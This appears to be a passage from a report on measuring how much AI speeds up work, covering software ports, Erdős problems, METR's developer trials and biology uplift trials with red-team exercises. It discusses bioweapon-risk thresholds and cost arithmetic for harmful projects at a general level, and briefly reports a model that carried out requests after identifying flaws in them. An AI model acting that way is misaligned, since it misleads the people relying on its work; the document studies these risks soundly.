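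The port counts as cheaper work. Programmers have always been able to translate software from one language to another, and Sumner had ported part of another program by hand when he started Bun. He had the skill to port Bun by hand too, but couldn't spare a year to do it. The port was probably not a Cadillac task either, since crashes were a serious problem for Bun and The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the new version fixed 128 bugs. His refusal to do it by hand shows only that he valued it less than a year of the team's other work, so it could still have been worth a lot to him.

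In mathematics it is easier to show that a result is new to the world. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and some remain unsolved mainly because few people have tried them. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom therefore picked 68 he considered both important and difficult from the 652 that were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch, a research institute, gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution had to be a proof or disproof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

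Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five problems solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Quoting only the successful attempts would therefore understate the cost per solution through a selection effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by the end of October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

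Nobody knows whether mathematicians would have taken a year or a century to solve these problems unaided, so the speed-up can't be calculated. AI's success also doesn't show that people could never have found the proofs. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton as saying that AI models are dramatically changing mathematical research, but he has himself solved dozens of Erdős problems over several decades. The results are new to the world, but it remains unclear whether AI made them possible or brought them forward at a lower cost.

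It can be hard to establish even whether a result is new. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools, and biologists first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in DNA. Anthropic had set about 950 AI agents to search a huge database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, the agents had collected 3,500 examples and picked out the 20 most promising. One agent had flagged a row of repeats beside an unusual enzyme, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

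Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described the same system. His group had worked on it for four years, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He called the two results "essentially the same finding" in an email quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account, but said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had used more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account suggested.

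If Mestre is right, the system had already been discovered but not published. His four years are still a poor baseline for Claude's 21 hours, because they presumably covered much more than spotting the repeats and because he had used Claude extensively in his own research. Anthropic estimated, in a figure also reported by Scripps News, that an experienced scientist might need weeks to months for this type of analysis. By that estimate, Claude sped up work that a scientist could have done without it.

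Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the Anthropic paper behind the announcement. Ordinary software searches only for features that someone has specified in advance, so experts have had to look at the sequences themselves to notice anything unexpected, and there are far too many sequences for them to do that. Their search covered 1.9 billion groups of proteins. An expert could have examined any one group, but no team could have examined them all as closely.

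That seems right about the search as a whole, but someone might still have found this system without it. Other researchers published the virus's genome in 2021. They had identified the enzyme but, according to Anthropic's study as summarised in Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), had not described the repeats or their partner gene. Anthropic also gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. So the repeats were fairly easy for a model to notice once it had been shown where to look. The test doesn't show how much Anthropic's biologists contributed to choosing where to look.

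### Novelty in Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also depend on novelty. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping well-resourced teams develop novel ones.

"Novel" here describes the weapon, not the user's ability to make it. The central case for CB-1, the "non-novel" threshold, is a science graduate who could never have made a known weapon before and now can, although this ability is entirely new for her. A state laboratory that could have recruited the right specialist, but uses a model because it is quicker, has only sped up work it could already do. If the weapon it develops is new, the case falls under CB-2.

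Classifying by weapon is useful because new and known weapons call for different precautions. A new weapon may defeat vaccines and detectors designed for known ones, whoever makes it. The concern with a known weapon is that many more people could have it. But the labels can mislead readers into thinking that CB-1 is about doing old things a little faster.

Both thresholds also leave a gap, because neither is aimed mainly at state programmes that already make known weapons and could make them faster with AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains changes to the filters on biology questions, describes uplift as giving a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". That is a worry about newly possible work. The post also raises a worry about cheaper work, warning that access to the most advanced models could accelerate the weapons programmes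 that several states probably maintain already.

### Whether cheaper work can be a hazard

Someone could argue that only newly possible work should worry anyone. People who could already carry out an attack, and haven't, are presumably held back by something other than the work it would take, such as fear of being caught or not wanting to do it. Cutting that work by 30% leaves those reasons in place. Nearly all the work that AI speeds up is useful or harmless, so a developer that restricted models for saving people time would give up large benefits to prevent very little harm. On this view, a developer should ask whether its model lets anyone do something dangerous that they could not do before, and ignore how much time it saves.

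The reply is that a large enough fall in cost lets people do things they already intended to do but could not afford. In an illustration with invented numbers, a harmful project costs $10 million, and 200 groups would carry it out if they could afford to. In world A, their budgets are spread out so that each halving of the cost doubles the number of groups that can pay. In world B, one group has $10 million and the other 199 have $50,000 each.

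| Cost of the project | Fall in cost | Groups able to pay in world A | Groups able to pay in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | 1 | 1 |
| $5 million | 2-fold | 2 | 1 |
| $1 million | 10-fold | 10 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 100-fold | 100 | 1 |
| $50,000 | 200-fold | 200 | 200 |

In world A, halving the cost doubles the number of groups that could do harm. In world B, cutting the cost a hundredfold adds no groups, but halving it again adds 199. A speed-up figure alone can't distinguish these worlds, because the increase depends on how many groups have budgets between the old cost and the new one. A trial of how much a model improves participants' scores doesn't measure that.

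Falling costs can also increase the danger from a group that could already afford to try. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the group has $10 million, which once paid for a single attempt. If the cost falls to $1 million, the group can afford ten attempts, and its chance of at least one success rises to about 65% if the attempts are independent. Epoch's further attempts on the Erdős problems helped in a similar way, since Astra solved two of its five problems in only one of three tries.

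I think the reply refutes the claim that cheaper work is *never* a hazard. Whether a fall in cost makes work newly possible depends on who is doing the work and what they can spend. The same fall can be a convenience for one group and let another do work it couldn't afford before.

But it applies only to costs that AI can reduce. If $8 million of the $10 million goes on equipment and materials, a model that supplied all the expertise for free would lower the cost only to $8 million, which would add nobody in either world. Some obstacles are also hard to express in dollars, such as the practical skill needed for laboratory work. In the laboratory trial described earlier, access to language models did not improve novices' results on the main outcome. Software has fewer obstacles of this kind. Sumner needed no new equipment to rewrite Bun, and he went ahead once the work took 11 days instead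 of a year.

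## Randomised trials with experienced software developers

Sumner could only guess how long his rewrite of Bun would have taken without AI. METR has run two randomised trials to measure how much faster or slower experienced developers work with AI than without it. AI slowed them down in the first trial and probably sped them up in the second. But so many developers in the second trial avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusts the method to measure the size of the speed-up.

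Most earlier studies had either realistic work or a clean measure of productivity, but not both. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot were 56% faster, but a basic server is unlike most software work, and the model's training data probably included many similar ones. Other researchers studied people doing their real jobs and counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

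### The first trial

METR wanted to study real work, using a measure that AI couldn't inflate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were public and mature, and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One developer, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

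Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When a task allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR fixed the list of tasks before assigning them, so AI could not change the number of tasks. The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took them.

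They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, taking about two hours over each. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by fitting the equation

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\, \mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. Including the forecast allows for some tasks being harder than others. The proportional change in time due to AI is then $e^{\beta}-1$.

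Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Nearly everyone had expected AI to make the tasks faster. METR had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for accurate answers. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results are as follows.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI | Task speed-up |
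|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 119 | 0.84 |

The slowdown remained under many changes to the analysis. Becker and colleagues found much the same effect when they timed tasks from the screen recordings instead of the developers' reports. They also estimated some missing times for work that reviewers had not yet checked, and even extreme assumptions about these times gave a slowdown of between 14% and 23%. The small number of developers is a bigger weakness. Treating the 16 as a sample of all such developers gave a somewhat wider interval, and the lower end of the published interval was already close to zero.

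### Why AI slowed the developers down

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it should not have slowed them down unless they overestimated how useful it was. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including this over-optimism, which they thought probably contributed. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

Unreliable output was another likely cause. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing.

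The other three likely causes concern the setting. The projects were large and complex, the developers already knew them very well, and much of what they knew was not written down where the AI could find it. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought it had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues therefore thought their result was compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

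Becker and colleagues examined 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found that developers had used it in only 3, so cheating doesn't explain the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain it either, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI.

It is less clear whether the developers simply needed more practice. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected that the result mainly reflected a steep learning curve. He pointed out that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had been faster with AI. Becker and colleagues later learned that a second developer had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including him reduced the estimated speed-up for the experienced group from about 25% to roughly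 zero.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers with no more experience of their tools than those in this trial. He added that developers who use AI for years may get worse at working without it. A trial comparing their work with and without AI would then show a larger speed-up even if they were no faster with AI than before.

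The slowdown finding applies to tools from early 2025. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March of that year, before the release of Claude Opus 4. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that newer models already needed far less guidance, and that it would be a mistake to keep citing the result even three months later.

### The gap between perceived and measured speed

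The more lasting result may be that the developers misjudged their own speed. After weeks of work, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, almost as much as they had forecast. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Rush as saying that the trial does not fully explain why.

Developers find it hard to judge how AI affects their speed, partly because they do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken with or without AI. They may also mistake ease for speed. One participant said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it in some way, even if it didn't save them time.

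The developers were still good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and they had some sense of where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. So a developer's ranking of tasks by how much AI helps may be informative even when her estimate of the average effect is badly wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, which usually collect estimates of the average.

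### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which are AI systems that can work through a coding task largely on their own. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, and METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) published the results in February.

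| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but the returning developers' interval also includes a time saving of more than a third. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as METR's new finding, because METR had said that the data were too compromised to give a reliable answer.

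METR's main concern was which developers took part and which tasks they worked on. More developers than before said they would not do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on projects of their own choosing. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

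This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. The participant who warned against citing its results had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, or large open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance. By late 2025 the problem was serious enough that METR doubted the whole result.

Some of the recorded times were also hard to interpret. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent works for another 80 minutes while she does something else. AI has made the task 50% slower if we count the total time elapsed, but six times as fast if we count only the time she spent on it. Developers who ran several agents at once told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

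Other developers reported that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Some were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they complete will make unaided work look faster than it is.

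### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. A developer might have two tasks like that and eight ordinary ones, which take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and submit only the ordinary ones.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 8 | 16 | 15.2 | 5% |
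| Withheld | 2 | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| All her work | 10 | 56 | 19.2 | 66% |

The trial would find a saving of 5%, although AI makes her work as a whole almost three times as fast. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen what to submit. (Even with all ten tasks, an analysis like the one in the first trial would report a saving of about 39%, since it gives a 2-hour task as much weight as a 20-hour one.)

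The 66% may still be too high an estimate of AI's value to her, because the withheld tasks could be Cadillac tasks, which she would never have done by hand. Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit their agents.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds, and its *Progress Report* (2026) said that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because METR relied partly on conversations with participants, and its first trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. Refusing to work without AI doesn't prove a speed-up either, since people may just enjoy using it. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

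The developers could tell which tasks suit AI better than others, which is a stronger reason to think that the estimates are too low. If they withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, those tasks probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted. This supports METR's view of the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size.

### An independent reanalysis

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to examine how much the effect varied. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across all the developers, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain the most saved 25%.

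TFD then made a rough adjustment for the missing work. It assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large gains, and said the figure was not a best guess.

Those assumptions were generous about how many tasks were missing, because METR's 30% to 50% is the proportion of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and the proportion of tasks withheld could be much smaller than half. But they may have been too cautious about how much AI sped up the missing tasks, which need not resemble anything in the data. If nobody submits a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, no adjustment to the remaining tasks can show how large that gain was. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference between tasks larger, and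 gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 5% and 12% could be partly or wholly due to chance.

### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has proposed several replacements, and each would fix one problem at some cost.

If METR assigned fixed tasks, developers couldn't withhold the ones that suit AI. But METR would have to find tasks that resemble real work, and experts would no longer be working on their own projects, which is what made its first trial unusual. Developers who refuse to work without AI would still decline to take part.

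METR could randomise people instead of tasks, assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove some of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but developers who dislike doing half their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more. The results would also be less precise, because METR would have only 57 developers to compare, and they differ greatly in speed whether or not they use AI. In the second trial, it could compare more than 800 tasks, many of them done by the same person.

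Developers might agree to work without AI for a few days if METR paid them enough. This could be affordable, since the first trial involved roughly 490 hours of work on tasks, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour. But such a short experiment could not show what happens as people spend months learning to use the tools or reorganising their work around them.

METR also plans to rely more on evidence that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. One method is to have a language model read records of coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this on the records of seven of its own staff and concluded that the method probably overstates AI's benefit, partly because the records leave out everything people did without AI. Another method is to use questionnaires. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking mainly about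 the value of their work rather than its speed.

As of mid-November 2026, METR's list of shorter research updates, *Notes*, included work on economic models and on the rate of discoveries in mathematics and cybersecurity, but no new trial with developers.

### From software developers to AI researchers

METR ran the first trial partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and it sought some participants among contributors to AI software. But the trials measured a *task speed-up* in programming. They did not cover design discussions, the review of other people's code, or the planning and interpretation of experiments that take up much of an AI researcher's time.

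A modest speed-up in coding also produces a smaller gain in research output. In the simplest of Kwa's models, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, the 1.22 speed-up METR measured for returning developers would give a researcher uplift of only about 1.10. This is consistent with his much higher estimate for Anthropic, whose staff were using more capable models several months later.

METR's second trial may be missing the developers who most resemble staff at AI companies. METR thinks it probably lacks data on the most active users of AI, and companies that build coding agents are likely to employ many of them. A company could run its own trial and require staff to take part, but it would have to accept slower work from the group without AI.

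Even that trial would face the baseline problem that Rush described. Taking AI away from someone who has relied on it for a year shows how much slower she is without it now. She might have been faster without it if she had never started using it, because she would have kept up her skills and arranged her work differently. The trial therefore measures what a company would lose by switching off its AI tools tomorrow. To learn how much AI has sped up research since people began using it, the company would need a comparison with people who had never come to rely on it, and by 2026 METR was already struggling to find developers willing to do even half their work without AI.

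## Trials of AI help with hazardous biology

Researchers who study AI and biological weapons cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so their trials have to use less dangerous tasks. Much of the disagreement about these trials is over how far the results apply to real weapons. Recruiting people to work without AI is easier than it was for METR, which could study developers doing their real work but had trouble finding people who would do it without AI. Plenty of novices will spend weeks in a laboratory without a language model.

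### Harmless tasks and fair comparisons

Researchers choose harmless laboratory tasks that need some of the same skills as making a biological weapon, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing safe viruses. These tasks are everyday work in medical research. Other studies only ask participants to write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people wrote plans and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed.

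A good stand-in task is hard to find. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the task must stay safe even when people get it wrong and should resemble something a specific kind of attacker would need to do. They also want hardly anyone to be able to finish it without AI, because AI has little room to help if most of the internet group succeeds. But if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails with or without AI, researchers learn just as little from the trial.

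Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking stand-ins by having researchers rate tasks on many features, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and test whether results on one predict results on similar ones. They suggest trusting a stand-in only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in new results on similar tasks, a modest standard that could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

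The comparison group has the internet because an attacker would have it too. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions:

- a person alone, with search engines and other ordinary tools;
- the AI alone;
- the person and the AI together.

The AI-alone condition allows a second ratio besides uplift, which they call synergy:

$$S = \frac{\text{person with AI}}{\text{the better of person alone and AI alone}}$$

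Suppose a novice scores 20 alone, the model scores 60 alone, and together they score 50. The uplift is 2.5 (50/20), but the synergy is 0.83 (50/60). The novice would have done better by copying the model's answer, so a trial without an AI-alone condition would understate the help available to her. Laboratory trials have no simple AI-alone condition, because a person or machine has to do the physical work.

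### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study came close to the three-condition design, and added scores from human experts on some tests. They recruited 57 novices. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without the models. The study covered eight sets of problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

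The headline figure of 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an odds ratio can look larger than the change in probability. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with the models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts still scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% against 25.3%. These comparisons may overstate how well novices with models perform relative to experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

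On the pathogen test, the average model working alone scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the novices with models, so the synergy was about 1. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, and the synergy was about 0.5. These novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

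Some novices may have been too sceptical of the models. More than four-fifths tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a test where the model is usually more likely to be right than the person checking it, but it would be a worse habit in a laboratory if the model were often wrong.

The models gave no measurable help on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key published paper. If so, much of the models' value elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. The evidence is weak, since the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

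### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the main evidence on whether such gains carry over to physical work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between late June and late August 2025.

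All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people at random to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the second group from using AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask anyone for help, online or in person.

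The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

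The primary endpoint was completing the three middle tasks, which together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may have helped with individual tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that would arise by chance less often. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the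 group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

### What a null result with nine successes can rule out

Only nine participants succeeded, so a few more successes could have reversed the result. If three more participants with models had completed the sequence, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, and it chose the number of participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested, so far fewer participants finished. If the models had really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

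The researchers later combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information than the nine successes could provide. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% *credible interval*, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. For the three middle tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

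These estimates are a better guide than the raw ratio to whether the models helped, but the researchers chose the method after the results were in. More people succeeded at growing cells than at any other later task, so the estimates for harder tasks probably depend heavily on that result. Both intervals still include no effect and some reduction in success.

The trial is still strong evidence against a fivefold uplift, though weak evidence against a doubling, at least for these people and these models. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of a safety concern. An uplift of that size would have meant about 25 successes among the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded.

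The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about the trial. They had expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that several people then lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the group's forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after its members saw the results and each other's predictions. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

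### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

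On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the task, and one of the five without it did. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The paper reports a total of three for the other group, but its description of who succeeded on each attempt adds up to two.

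Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such small studies are more useful for observing how people use AI than for testing whether it works. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The later set-up with o1 seemed to fix this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

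### Why gains at the computer shrink in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues and Active Site both used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain why the results at the computer differed from those in the laboratory.

The usual explanation is that biologists rely on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as knowing how healthy cells look or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. People usually pick it up by watching others and practising. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

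But practical skill can't be the whole explanation. Active Site had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half the internet group managed it. It was also the task where the models seemed to help most. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, which involved a lot of planning. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

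An experienced biologist might have noticed these errors. Many biology tests for models use questions written by experts in technical language, so a high score is better evidence that a model could help an expert than that it could help a novice. A novice has to know what to ask, recognise bad answers and put good ones into practice at every stage of a task, whereas a model taking a written test earns credit for each correct answer.

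Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. This is another reason to be careful with uplift estimates from people who haven't relied on a model for long.

### Specialists with the newest models

The published evidence on specialists comes mostly from shorter exercises that developers run or commission before releasing a model. None of the exercises described here tested the resulting plans in a laboratory. Anthropic ran several exercises for Claude Mythos 5, mostly using an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026.

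| Exercise | Who used the model | Comparison | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology red team, Mythos 5 | Specialists inside and outside Anthropic | Earlier models | The specialists, including a Deloitte panel |
| Biological attack scenarios, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | No group without the model described | The teams and outside experts |
| Crop-disease exercise, Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Generalists against plant-disease specialists, all with the model | Independent experts |
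| Chemical weapons trial, Mythos 5 | Seven chemists | Three chemists with only the internet | Outside experts |
| Manual assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio's own biologists | No control group described | The same biologists |

A *red team* looks for dangerous uses of a model by trying them out. Specialists on Anthropic's biology red teams consistently found that Mythos 5 made expert research faster and broader, and two rated it as at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist. They also found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, made optimistic plans that it had to retract, and sometimes carried out requests even after identifying flaws in them. In the attack-scenario trial, teams thought the model had helped them moderately or a lot at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

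Anthropic got its strongest evidence of a dangerous capability from the crop-disease exercise, in which six pairs had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and two of these specialists were world-leading experts. The other three pairs included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise on at least some tasks.

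Six pairs are too few to be confident of that. If all six were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

The graders estimated that the pairs' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long as the two days it took. Such estimates can greatly overstate the value AI adds.

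Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had also tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. *Section 2*, another page of the summary, reports that those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology task, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures compare Mythos Preview with an older model rather than with the internet.

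SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model outscored every human expert on each of its four knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists also judged that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, though people still had to make up for its limited judgement. SecureBio chose its own methods, with some advice from OpenAI on getting the most out of the model. In April, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 also outscored all its experts on knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical computer tasks were less conclusive.

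### Who decides that uplift is significant

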